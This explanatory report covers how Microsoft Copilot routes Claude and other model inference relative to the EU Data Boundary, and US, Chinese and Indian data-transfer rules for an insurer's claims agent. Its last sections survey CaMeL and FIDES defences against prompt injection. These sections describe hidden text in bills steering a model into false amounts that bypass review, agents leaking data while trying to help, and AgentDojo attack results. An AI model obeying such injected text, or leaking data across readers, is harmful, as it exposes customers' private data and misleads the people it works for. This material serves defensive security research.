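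Within two weeks, Microsoft had told customers that the general default would change too. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that on December 9 Microsoft will turn Claude on for EU and EFTA customers that have never chosen a setting. It will stay off where an administrator has disabled it. Companies that allow Claude only in the Office apps will lose that option, and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) adds that they will move to "All users" unless they choose another setting first. That change could let an insurer's staff build agents with Claude in Copilot Studio, even if the insurer wanted it only for spreadsheets.

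Microsoft plans to turn Claude on by December 9 but has promised the move only by the end of the year, so Claude could be on before the move is complete. A cautious administrator would keep Claude off until Microsoft confirms that the company's processing has moved.

Lamanna also wrote that customers "will no longer need to choose between access to Claude models" and regional processing, but they will still have to choose for the most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Using either model requires that Anthropic retain data, and Microsoft's customer agreement, including its data protection commitments, does not cover what Anthropic stores. These models have a separate setting, which remains off.

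| Setting | Default for EU and EFTA customers | Where the data goes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude throughout Copilot | Off; on from December 9 if nobody has chosen a setting | United States, moving into the boundary in December | Global Administrator in early 2026; AI Administrator by November |
| Claude in the Office apps only | On from May 4; ends on December 9 | Outside the boundary until Claude moves | AI Administrator |
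| Flex routing | On for new accounts and many older ones | United States, Canada or Australia at peak load | AI Administrator |
| Claude models that retain data | Off | Anthropic stores it, outside Microsoft's agreement | Administrators, through a separate setting |

Copilot Studio, Power Platform and Dynamics 365 have their own flex routing setting. It can be stricter than the main one but not looser, so turning flex routing off in the main settings also turns it off for these products.

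### A file in Frankfurt and a model in Virginia

Suppose the insurer's files are in Frankfurt and Weber, the adjuster, asks Copilot to summarise the Lisbon claim.

1. Copilot finds the claim file and related emails, using Weber's access rights.
2. It combines text from them with Weber's question to make a prompt.
3. It sends the prompt to a data centre where the model is running. The model reads the text and writes a summary.
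4. The summary comes back to Weber, and Microsoft stores it, along with the prompt, in the insurer's region.

An auditor who later checked the stored data would find all of it in Europe, even if step 3 took place in Virginia. The location of step 3 can depend on the model Copilot uses, the load on European data centres, and the settings an administrator chose. If Weber asked the same question twice in one day with flex routing on, Microsoft could process it on a different continent each time.

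As with other hosted agents, the insurer's egress controls can't detect whether a prompt is processed inside or outside the EU. Copilot shows an indicator when it uses Claude, but Microsoft's flex routing page describes no similar indicator for prompts processed outside the EU. The insurer therefore has to rely on its settings and on Microsoft to follow them.

The person who builds an agent can also affect where its processing happens. In Copilot Studio the builder picks the model, so before the December move, choosing Claude over an OpenAI model also meant processing in the United States. An employee comparing how well the two models wrote German might not have realised this. Administrators can prevent such choices by restricting which models builders may use.

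### An agent's other steps

Copilot Cowork turns a request into a plan and carries it out across Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other Microsoft apps, according to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*. It runs in Microsoft's cloud, uses Claude for the harder reasoning, and asks for approval before applying changes. One claim could involve dozens of inference requests, many containing text from the file.

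Even if all that inference stays in Europe, some of the agent's other activity falls outside the boundary. For example, Cowork may search the web through Bing to check whether a Lisbon hospital exists. Copilot writes a query of a few words, removes the identifiers of the user and the company, and doesn't normally send the whole prompt or a whole document. But Microsoft states that neither the boundary nor its data protection addendum, the contract that governs how it processes customers' data, applies to these queries. Microsoft handles them as an independent data controller, although it promises not to use them for advertising or to train foundation models.

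Even a short search query can reveal sensitive information. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks who their manager is and what public information exists about that person, and the query contains the manager's name. In another, a user mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, and Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". If Weber asked about an unusual treatment on the Lisbon bill, the query could include the names of the treatment and the hospital. It would not include the patient's name unless Copilot selected it as a useful search term.

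Web search is on by default, but administrators can turn it off entirely or only in Copilot's Work mode, which uses company files, leaving it on for general questions. The second option would suit the insurer better than a complete ban, since adjusters could still look up exchange rates. Administrators can search the logs for the exact queries that Copilot sent, but by then Bing has received them. Companies that build their own agents on Azure face a similar exception. Microsoft warns in its contract terms that the Grounding with Bing Search feature sends customer data outside the customer's "compliance and Geo boundary".

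Connectors to other companies' services are also outside the boundary. If an administrator connects Copilot to the translation service in the United States, Microsoft treats the transfer as the customer's choice and doesn't block it. The same applies when a user installs a Teams store app that has its own terms, or sends an email to someone abroad. This is reasonable, since Microsoft doesn't control other companies' servers, and blocking the email in step 6 would stop the insurer from writing to customers in Brazil.

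Microsoft tells customers to check the privacy statement and terms of use of each agent built by another company. Suppose the insurer adds a partner's fraud-checking agent to Copilot. An adjuster who uses it in the same window may assume that Copilot's promises apply, but the partner could send the hospital bill to a model in any country its terms allow. The insurer would need to treat the partner like any other recipient in its catalogue of approved services, which the AEPD recommends keeping.

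The boundary also does nothing to stop a leak. EchoLeak's stolen data appears to have left through one of Microsoft's European servers.

### Capacity and residency

Microsoft defends flex routing by arguing that demand for Copilot sometimes exceeds what its European data centres can handle. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026), by independent specialists in Microsoft's products, attributes this to a shortage of the graphics chips that run the models. Time zones help explain why sending requests abroad works. When it is 10 a.m. in Munich, it is 4 a.m. in New York, so American data centres probably have chips to spare.

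Microsoft says these peaks in demand are usually short. A customer that refuses flex routing keeps its inference in Europe during them, but presumably gets slower answers. TechRadar's *Trust cannot be claimed. It needs to be earned through our actions* reports that Microsoft aims to increase its European data-centre capacity by 40 percent, which should make peaks rarer if demand doesn't grow faster.

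Microsoft also points out that it encrypts data in transit and in storage, binds Anthropic by contract, and keeps stored data in Europe, apart from limited coded data that may go abroad. Kelly, in *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, describes a programme under which staff living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by Microsoft engineers to European customers' data. Encryption doesn't answer the objection that the data is processed abroad, since the model still has to read the prompt.

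Microsoft announced in-country processing of Copilot prompts and responses in 15 countries, for customers that want a stricter limit than the EU boundary. Australia, Britain, India and Japan were to get it by the end of 2025, and Germany and ten others in 2026. It applies only "under normal operations" and only to models hosted on Azure OpenAI, which excludes Claude. A German insurer that needed processing to stay in Germany could not use Claude, even after the December move, and would also want to ask what Microsoft does outside normal operations.

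Critics object mostly to the defaults. TechRadar warned that flex routing might put businesses in breach of the GDPR. Proton, which sells competing privacy-focused services, complained that customers now have to monitor a vendor's announcements, work out what they mean and adjust settings to stay compliant. The complaint is fair despite Proton's commercial interest. Between April and December, European customers faced three separate changes to defaults, and in the first two, doing nothing could send data out of Europe.

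Office 365 for IT Pros overstates the boundary by describing it as Microsoft's guarantee that data will stay in the EU so that customers can comply with the law. Microsoft lists many exceptions, and inference in the United States can be lawful if the insurer has a valid transfer mechanism. But the insurer would have to add the United States, Canada and Australia to its transfer records, and a single prompt sent outside Europe would break any promise to a client to process data only in Europe.

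Microsoft could have avoided most of this by leaving flex routing off and asking customers to turn it on. Fewer customers would have agreed, so Microsoft would have had less relief at peak times. Because Microsoft turned it on for them instead, their compliance departments have to deal with part of its capacity problem.

### Other ways to run a model in Europe

The insurer could instead build its own agent and choose where the model runs, but it may not have a European option. Microsoft's developer platform, Foundry, also offers Claude, but InfoQ (2026) reported in July that customers could choose only a global deployment or a data zone in the United States. It quotes a consultant on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason. The November announcement concerned Copilot, so an insurer that wants Claude through Foundry would need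 to check whether its deployment options have changed.

According to Microsoft's change log for the boundary, OpenAI's models on the same platform may also process customer data outside it if they are deployed with the "global" option, added in July 2024. A developer who selects that option for an agent could therefore undo a commitment that the insurer's lawyers had negotiated.

*Anthropic Claude in the Enterprise* (2026), an article by the German law firm Heuking, found no certification for Anthropic under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. An insurer that bought Claude directly from Anthropic and sent claims to it in the United States would therefore have to rely on standard contractual clauses. Heuking mentions Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, cloud services that also offer Claude, as alternatives.

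Copilot costs $30 per user per month on top of a company's existing Microsoft subscription, according to IDM, and the EU Data Boundary costs nothing extra. For an insurer that already uses Microsoft 365, the cheapest way to keep inference in Europe is probably to use OpenAI's models in Copilot with flex routing turned off.

Whichever service it chooses, the insurer should ask what happens to prompts that a safety filter flags. InfoQ reports that even when Claude runs on Azure, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic for review. Most hospital bills would probably not be flagged, but a claim describing a drug overdose or a stabbing might be.

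## US, Chinese and Indian data rules applied to one workflow

Keeping Copilot's inference in Europe helps an insurer keep its promises to European clients, but it helps much less once the insurer sells policies on other continents, where keeping data in the region can involve several different duties. The main US rule depends on who can read the data. China's rules depend on how many people's data leaves the country and how sensitive it is, while India's central bank regulates where payment records are stored.

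Suppose the Munich insurer now has subsidiaries in Boston, Shanghai and Mumbai that sell travel policies to local customers. Its claims agent still runs in Munich and handles claims for all three. To save money, the insurer has replaced its American translation service with one in Singapore that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company.

### The US rule: who can read the data

The Data Security Program, codified as 28 CFR Part 202, has applied since April 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls its restrictions "effectively export controls". They limit business deals that would give a "country of concern" or a "covered person" access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. In July 2026, eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* listed China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

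Covered persons include foreign companies that are based or organised in one of those countries, or at least half owned by such countries or other covered persons. They also include foreign individuals who live mainly in one of those countries, or who work for one of their governments or a covered company. The Attorney General can designate others, wherever they are.

Data counts as bulk once it covers more than a set number of Americans within 12 months:

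| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other data on a person's molecular biology, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

Health data includes payments for treatment, so a hospital bill qualifies. If a data set mixes types, the lowest applicable threshold applies. There is no minimum for data that a seller markets as concerning US government staff, or for precise location data from listed government sites. Anonymised and encrypted data counts in full, so replacing names with codes doesn't reduce the amount that counts.

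The U.S. Department of Justice regulation *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* counts the mere ability to read or copy data as access, and disregards any security measures when determining whether a deal falls under the rule. Suppose the Boston subsidiary gave a Chinese vendor's hosted agent a token for a mailbox containing 15,000 customers' hospital bills. Under that definition, the deal would pass the threshold on the day Boston granted the token, even if the agent only ever read 40 messages.

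A US company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, or make any covered deal that gives such a person access to bulk genomic data. Other contracts with vendors, employees and investors are "restricted", which means a US company may sign them if it meets security requirements set by CISA and the program's other duties, such as audits. The security requirements have to keep covered persons from data that they could, with commonly available technology, read or link to individuals. A Chinese board member can do the job under those conditions, but a translator can't, because translating a bill requires reading it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, says that the requirements effectively prohibit some services unless the department grants a licence, though the department expects such cases to be rare.

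Storage location hardly matters under this rule. Boston may keep its customers' records in Frankfurt or São Paulo. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives an example in which contracts to store bulk data at a data centre inside the United States are restricted because the government has designated the operator a covered person.

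The rule exempts deals that are an ordinary part of providing financial services, including insurance, but the exemption depends on the activity, not the type of company. In one official example, a US bank may use a data centre in a country of concern to process payments to Americans there, but can't claim the exemption for payments between people in the United States. By the same reasoning, if a Boston customer falls ill in Shanghai, the insurer could probably send the bill to the Shanghai hospital for checking. It would have more trouble justifying a Chinese-owned translator for a bill from Lisbon, since the claim doesn't require one.

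The insurer's Shanghai subsidiary is also a covered person, because it is a Chinese company. An exemption for corporate groups covers routine matters such as payroll and customer support, but not research and development, so the Boston office couldn't send its claims in bulk to engineers in Shanghai to improve the agent. If every office shares one agent with one memory, the insurer also has to stop Shanghai staff from retrieving Boston's claims through the agent.

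Civil penalties can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* reports that private plaintiffs have also begun citing the rule in privacy lawsuits, although it gives them no right to sue.

### China's export rules: how many people, and how sensitive

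The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) sort exports of personal data into tiers based on how many people's data the exporter has sent out of mainland China since January 1 of the current year.

| Exported since January 1 | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of the steps below |
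| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive data on more than 1 million people | Government security assessment |
| Sensitive data on more than 10,000 people | Government security assessment |

According to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, any export of "important data" also needs an assessment, but a company can assume its data isn't important unless the authorities have notified it or published a designation. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment at much lower volumes. A successful assessment is valid for three years. Certification is the newest route, and its rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

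Chinese law classifies medical information and financial accounts as sensitive, so the Shanghai subsidiary normally needs a contract or certification before sending even one hospital bill to Munich. The US rule doesn't cover health data until it involves more than 10,000 people. Storing the bills in Shanghai wouldn't avoid the Chinese requirement, because under the regulator's 2024 filing guide, data counts as exported if someone abroad can query or download it. The EDPB takes a similar view of remote access to a European database.

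The 2024 order exempts exports that a company needs to carry out a contract with the person concerned. Its examples include cross-border payments and hotel bookings but not insurance claims, so relying on it in Shanghai would be risky. China's free-trade zones have also published "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the formal routes. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* reports that such lists have eased exports in 17 fields. One is reinsurance, but that covers insurers, so it wouldn't obviously help with a holidaymaker's claim.

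An agent could also accidentally make the insurer lose an exemption. Suppose the insurer sends German bills from Munich to Shanghai for checking. Article 4 of the order exempts sending the results back, provided that no personal data from inside China has been added. If the agent compared a German bill with a Shanghai customer's and included both in its answer, the exemption would no longer apply.

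### India's rules: payment records at home

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India directed payment companies and banks to store the full details of payments only in India. In June 2019 it clarified that they may process a payment abroad if they bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever comes first, so weekends do not extend the deadline. For cross-border payments, a copy of the data on the Indian part may stay abroad. In 2021 the Reserve Bank enforced the directive by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new domestic customers until they complied.

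The directive binds banks and payment companies, which must ensure that their vendors follow it. An insurer would probably encounter it as a term in its contract with its bank. At step 5 of the Munich workflow, the finance agent handles an Indian customer's account number and the payment amount. Copies may remain in the agent's memory, the model vendor's logs and the insurer's security records. The directive covers details such as amounts and transaction references as well as names, so even the coded event log that the insurer wants to keep for a year could break the 24-hour limit. The insurer could keep those logs in India, or the agent could send only a claim number to a payment system in Mumbai, which would fill in the account and amount.

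In 2015, India's insurance regulator separately required insurers to hold electronic records of Indian policies and claims only in data centres in India, so an insurer could not keep them in the Frankfurt database.

India's general privacy law is much less strict about where data goes. Section 16 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 allows transfers to any country unless the government restricts it by notification, and leaves stricter Indian laws in force. The government published the Act's rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months before most duties begin. Section 16 is due to take effect in May 2027, so it does not restrict transfers in December 2026.

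### The six steps in three countries

The table assumes that each subsidiary signs the contracts for its own customers' claims. EU transfer law also applies because the insurer does the processing in Munich.

| Step | Boston customer | Shanghai customer | Mumbai customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the emailed claim | Free | Conditional: contract or certification, then an assessment above 10,000 people | Free if the stored record stays in India |
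| 2. Look up the customer in Frankfurt | Free | Conditional, as in step 1 | Barred: the record belongs in India |
| 3. Send text to the US model | Free | Conditional: the paperwork must cover the model vendor | Free |
| 4. Call the Singapore translator | Free up to 10,000 people, then barred in practice | Conditional: the paperwork must cover the translator | Free |
| 5. Pay from a local account | Free | Conditional: the agent sees bank details in Munich | Conditional: delete copies abroad within a day |
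| 6. Email the claimant | Free | Free | Free |

In step 4, the translator's Chinese ownership creates the problem for Boston but does not help Shanghai, because under Chinese law a bill sent to Singapore has left the country regardless of who owns the recipient.

If the Munich parent signed the translation contract instead, the deal would be between two foreign companies, which the US rule generally does not cover. But the rule forbids arrangements meant to evade it, and that ban applies to foreign companies too. Moving the contract to Munich after a lawyer had objected in Boston would look like evasion.

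To apply the table, something in the system has to know four facts at the moment of each call.

A single country field in the customer database isn't enough to show whether the US rule protects someone. The rule covers American citizens anywhere, permanent residents, and anyone physically in the United States. In an official example, Chinese citizens located there count as US persons. For a travel insurer, a customer's status could change between departure and return.

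Almost every claim includes a diagnosis or a bank account. A claim with only a name and a postal address would fall outside the US thresholds, which exclude contact details linked only to other contact details.

**The recipient's ownership** isn't visible from the domain on an allowlist, and the government's list of covered persons is incomplete by design. A Chinese company can also have the same 25 percent economic share of a translator under two ownership structures, only one of which makes the translator a covered person. If the Chinese company owns half of a Singapore holding company that owns half of the translator, the translator is a covered person. If it instead owns a quarter of each of two holding companies that each own half of the translator, the translator isn't.

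**The running total.** No single tool call contains this.

An agent shouldn't research a supplier's ownership while handling a claim. The insurer's catalogue of approved services could instead record each supplier's owners and the date someone last checked them.

### How small calls reach a threshold

Suppose that, starting on January 1, Boston sends the Singapore translator 45 hospital bills a day, each for a different customer and each in its own tool call. After 222 days the translator has received data on 9,990 people, and the eleventh bill on August 11 concerns the 10,001st. That call looks the same as every other, and a limit on the size of each request would not have blocked any of them.

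Several agents can also reach the threshold together. If the claims agent has sent the translator data on 4,000 people, the fraud agent 3,500 and the complaints agent 3,000, with no overlap, the total is 10,500, although each agent's own log would show a number well below the threshold.

The US rule adds up the deals between one US company and one foreign counterparty, while China's thresholds cover everything an exporter sends abroad. If Shanghai sent a different 4,000 people's bills to each of Munich, the model vendor and the translator, it would have exported sensitive data on 12,000 people and would need an assessment. Boston could send the same numbers to three unrelated covered persons without passing the US threshold with any of them, unless it had split the work to evade the rule.

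The US and Chinese rules also count customers over different periods. If bills for 6,000 customers go out between July and December, and bills for another 6,000 go out between January and June, the US total is 12,000 because its window covers any 12 months. China's count restarts on January 1, so neither year's count reaches 10,000 by the end of June.

The insurer therefore needs a separate counter for each rule, outside the agents and shared by all of them. The thresholds are numbers of people, so each counter must list the customers already counted, and the insurer should keep that list in coded form in the customers' own country. The counter must also reserve a place before each call, or two agents could both read a total of 9,999 and both proceed.

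The Justice Department is less demanding and expects companies to know how much data they handle only to the nearest order of magnitude. Pillsbury's *China Cross Border Data Controls* is stricter about exports from China and advises companies to keep clear track of how many people's data they export. An estimate is enough for a company with 500 customers or 5 million. But Boston, at 45 bills a day, would be over the threshold for part of the year, and it couldn't tell from an estimate when that was.

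The simplest fix is to choose a translator without a Chinese majority owner. That would remove the US problem and let Boston drop its counter, but Shanghai would still need one.

### The CLOUD Act: orders that follow the provider

Even if an insurer satisfies every rule about where its data is stored, US authorities may still be able to obtain that data. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and the company fought it up to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored. Officials still need a warrant or other legal process, and the provider can challenge it.

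On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he couldn't, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded.

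His answer is evidence about Microsoft's legal position, not evidence that American authorities had taken any French data. Carniaux could hardly have answered otherwise, since no company can promise to disobey a valid court order. But his answer does mean that the EU Data Boundary can't exclude such orders. For most of the Munich insurer's customers the risk is small, because investigators usually want data on particular suspects. It might matter more to a defence ministry that insures its officials' trips, since the claims would show who had travelled where.

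### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud promises to keep foreign governments, and sometimes foreign suppliers, from controlling the customer's data. The strongest versions depend on ownership, as the US data rule does. France's SecNumCloud certification caps non-European shareholders at 24 percent individually and 39 percent together. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, was set up to run Microsoft's software within those limits. A US court has much less power to compel an operator with no American parent and no American business. European ownership could also help if Washington ordered American companies to cut off a customer.

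American providers sell sovereign versions of their own clouds, with European staff and encryption keys that the customer holds. These measures make secret access harder, but the keys protect only stored files, not text that a model is processing. The parent company must still obey US courts.

European ownership doesn't fully protect data either. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to produce data held on servers outside Canada. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, similarly lets authorities in one member state order a provider that serves the EU to produce data regardless of where it is stored. A sovereign cloud therefore changes which governments can compel the provider to hand over data, and the Munich insurer may reasonably prefer German courts to American ones.

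With that preference, the insurer would have fewer models and tools to choose from and would probably pay more. A sensible compromise would be to process the defence ministry's claims on a European-owned service, with a model the insurer can run there, and leave claims for lost suitcases on Copilot.

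## CaMeL and FIDES: labels that follow data from step to step

An insurer that sends a defence ministry's claims to a European-owned service and lost-suitcase claims to Copilot needs software that tracks whose data the agent passes on in each call. The usual checks don't record this. A policy decision point checks which account is requesting access and to what, and an egress proxy checks where a request is going, but each normally evaluates one request at a time.

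Several permitted steps can therefore add up to a leak, as they did in the Munich attack. Limiting the agent's database rights to the customer on the open claim doesn't help when a claim involves two customers, such as travellers who shared a room. Once an adjuster opens the second record, the agent has both and could put one traveller's diagnosis in the other's letter.

Information-flow control instead attaches the rules to the data. Every item carries a label, and anything the agent derives from several items inherits the strictest combination of their labels. Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics for this in 1976.

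### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks an item as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from a mixture counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read an item. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. For a result z that draws on x and y:

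readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read a reply written after the agent has read both. The software therefore won't let the agent send that reply to Marco on its own. Without this restriction, the agent would have leaked the figures while trying to help, even though nobody had attacked it.

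Two rules use these labels. The first lets an agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced that action. The second lets it send information through a channel only if everyone on the channel may read that information. The second rule doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the injection can leak. A company may allow outgoing messages that satisfy either rule. If the agent chose to send a message before reading anything untrusted, the software treats its contents as something the user meant to share.

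### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone opens the email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which develops Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which Shumailov also co-wrote, describes how CaMeL works. CaMeL would handle the Munich claim as follows.

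1. The planning model receives the insurer's request and a description of each tool, but never the email or the hospital bill. It writes a short Python program that opens the email, fetches the customer record that the claims system has linked to it, has the bill translated, requests a payment and sends the letter.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps the result of each step in a variable that the planner can't read, and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.
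3. Where the program needs to understand text, for instance to find the amount on the bill, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the insurer's policy to the values in the call. It would refuse a letter that drew on a second customer's record, because the claimant isn't one of that record's permitted readers.

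Hidden text in the bill reaches only the quarantined model. It might make that model return a false amount, but it can't add a second lookup, because the planner finished the program before either model saw the bill. A false amount can still change which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program pays bills under €500 at once and sends larger ones to an adjuster, a falsely low amount can get a large bill paid without going to an adjuster. The insurer should therefore write its policy as if an attacker could reach every branch.

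This design is rigid because the planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add full descriptions of the output formats before their agents performed reasonably. A program written in advance may also have no step for something the planner didn't anticipate, such as a bill that mentions a transfer to a second hospital.

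### FIDES: an agent that keeps track of what it has read

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It maintains a running label for everything the model has read. When a tool returns something that would make this label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

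The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but if it does, the software treats its later decisions as influenced by untrusted data and refuses consequential actions such as payments.

FIDES can also include the form of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a company might let it influence actions that free text may not influence. The insurer could have the quarantined model sort each claim into medical, baggage, cancellation or other. Hidden text could put the claim in the wrong category, but it couldn't give the agent an instruction.

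FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choices, such as which tool it used next. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would, in effect, bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it had read something confidential.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and about 35 attacker goals. A tester pairs tasks with goals from the same environment and hides the attacker's instructions in material the agent will read. The benchmark records whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted. The version Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 949 such pairs.

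Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL with other defences in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the figures its developers published. All the results in the table come from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The three rows from Costa and colleagues are averages across the four environments.

| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Successful attacks |
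|---|---|---|
| None, in Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83% | 58% |
| CaMeL | 54% | 0% |
| None, in Costa and colleagues | 84% | 152 |
| Labels and policy checks, without hidden variables | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | 50% | 0 |

Labels and policy checks stopped the attacks even in a plain agent, but halved the number of tasks it completed. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain labelled agent grew from 8 points to 16. AgentDojo's automatic scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that the scorer had misjudged the attacks or that the policy deliberately allowed the action.

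Other researchers got lower task completion figures for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in an adapted run but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on the banking tasks alone. With policy checks on, it blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs. Turning the checks off roughly doubled the completed runs but let some attacks through. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, quote an early figure of 67 percent. The models, policies and versions of the test differed, so an insurer would have to measure the drop in completed tasks on its own claims.

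Running two models is also more expensive and slower. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times the normal number of input tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, and 2.7 times the output tokens. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails. That delay would annoy a customer in a chat window but hardly matters for a claim that takes days. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that version, the planning model accounted for most of the cost because it had to write long plans covering everything the screen might show.

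The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. To label the AgentDojo data, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an insurer can't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found the benchmark's attacks weak. When they used a simple filter, in which a model removes suspicious text from tool results, no attack succeeded and the agent still completed 74 percent of tasks.

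Newer models resist many of these attacks without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that undefended GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, while 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. They warn that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model tested this way. The case for labels depends more on how they work than on these scores, because the interpreter refuses a forbidden call even if no model has noticed the attack.

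Stronger models also lose less performance under such rules. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Garby and colleagues tested their own labelled agent with three models, and the attacker still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced a file before the user told the agent to read it and pay as it instructed. Labels don't distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a false one when the user has asked the agent to follow whatever the file contains. The Munich insurer has this problem with every claim, because it pays according to bills that outsiders send.

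### Fewer approvals, and the first products

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests compare the wrong things. An undefended agent looks more capable partly because the benchmark lets it act without asking for approval. Commercial agents usually ask a person before consequential actions, which leads to the approval fatigue that Anthropic found. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call breaks the policy. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

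The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a document, so if an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. An adjuster in Munich could endorse a hospital bill once and let the agent do the rest, but the endorsement would also cover any hidden text, so the adjuster would need to see the same plain text that the agent reads.

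Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and on an option that makes GitHub's MCP server label its results. The server marks material from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting all private material is generous, since a contractor with access can write to a private repository. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* found no production-grade implementation of CaMeL.

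### Region labels: an illustration

CaMeL and FIDES label data by its source and its readers, but not by location. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), on agents in regulated financial firms, observes that classifications of agent security mostly leave out residency, because they treat the model as a fixed resource and ignore where it runs. Costa and colleagues' method could also handle location, because it works for any labels that have a well-defined strictest combination, and sets of regions do. The calculation below is an invented illustration and doesn't describe an existing product.

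Let R(x) be the set of regions to which the insurer may send item x. If the agent derives y from items x₁ to xₙ, then

R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

The software allows a call that sends y to a recipient in region r only if r is in R(y). If a vendor may process y in several regions, all of them must be in R(y).

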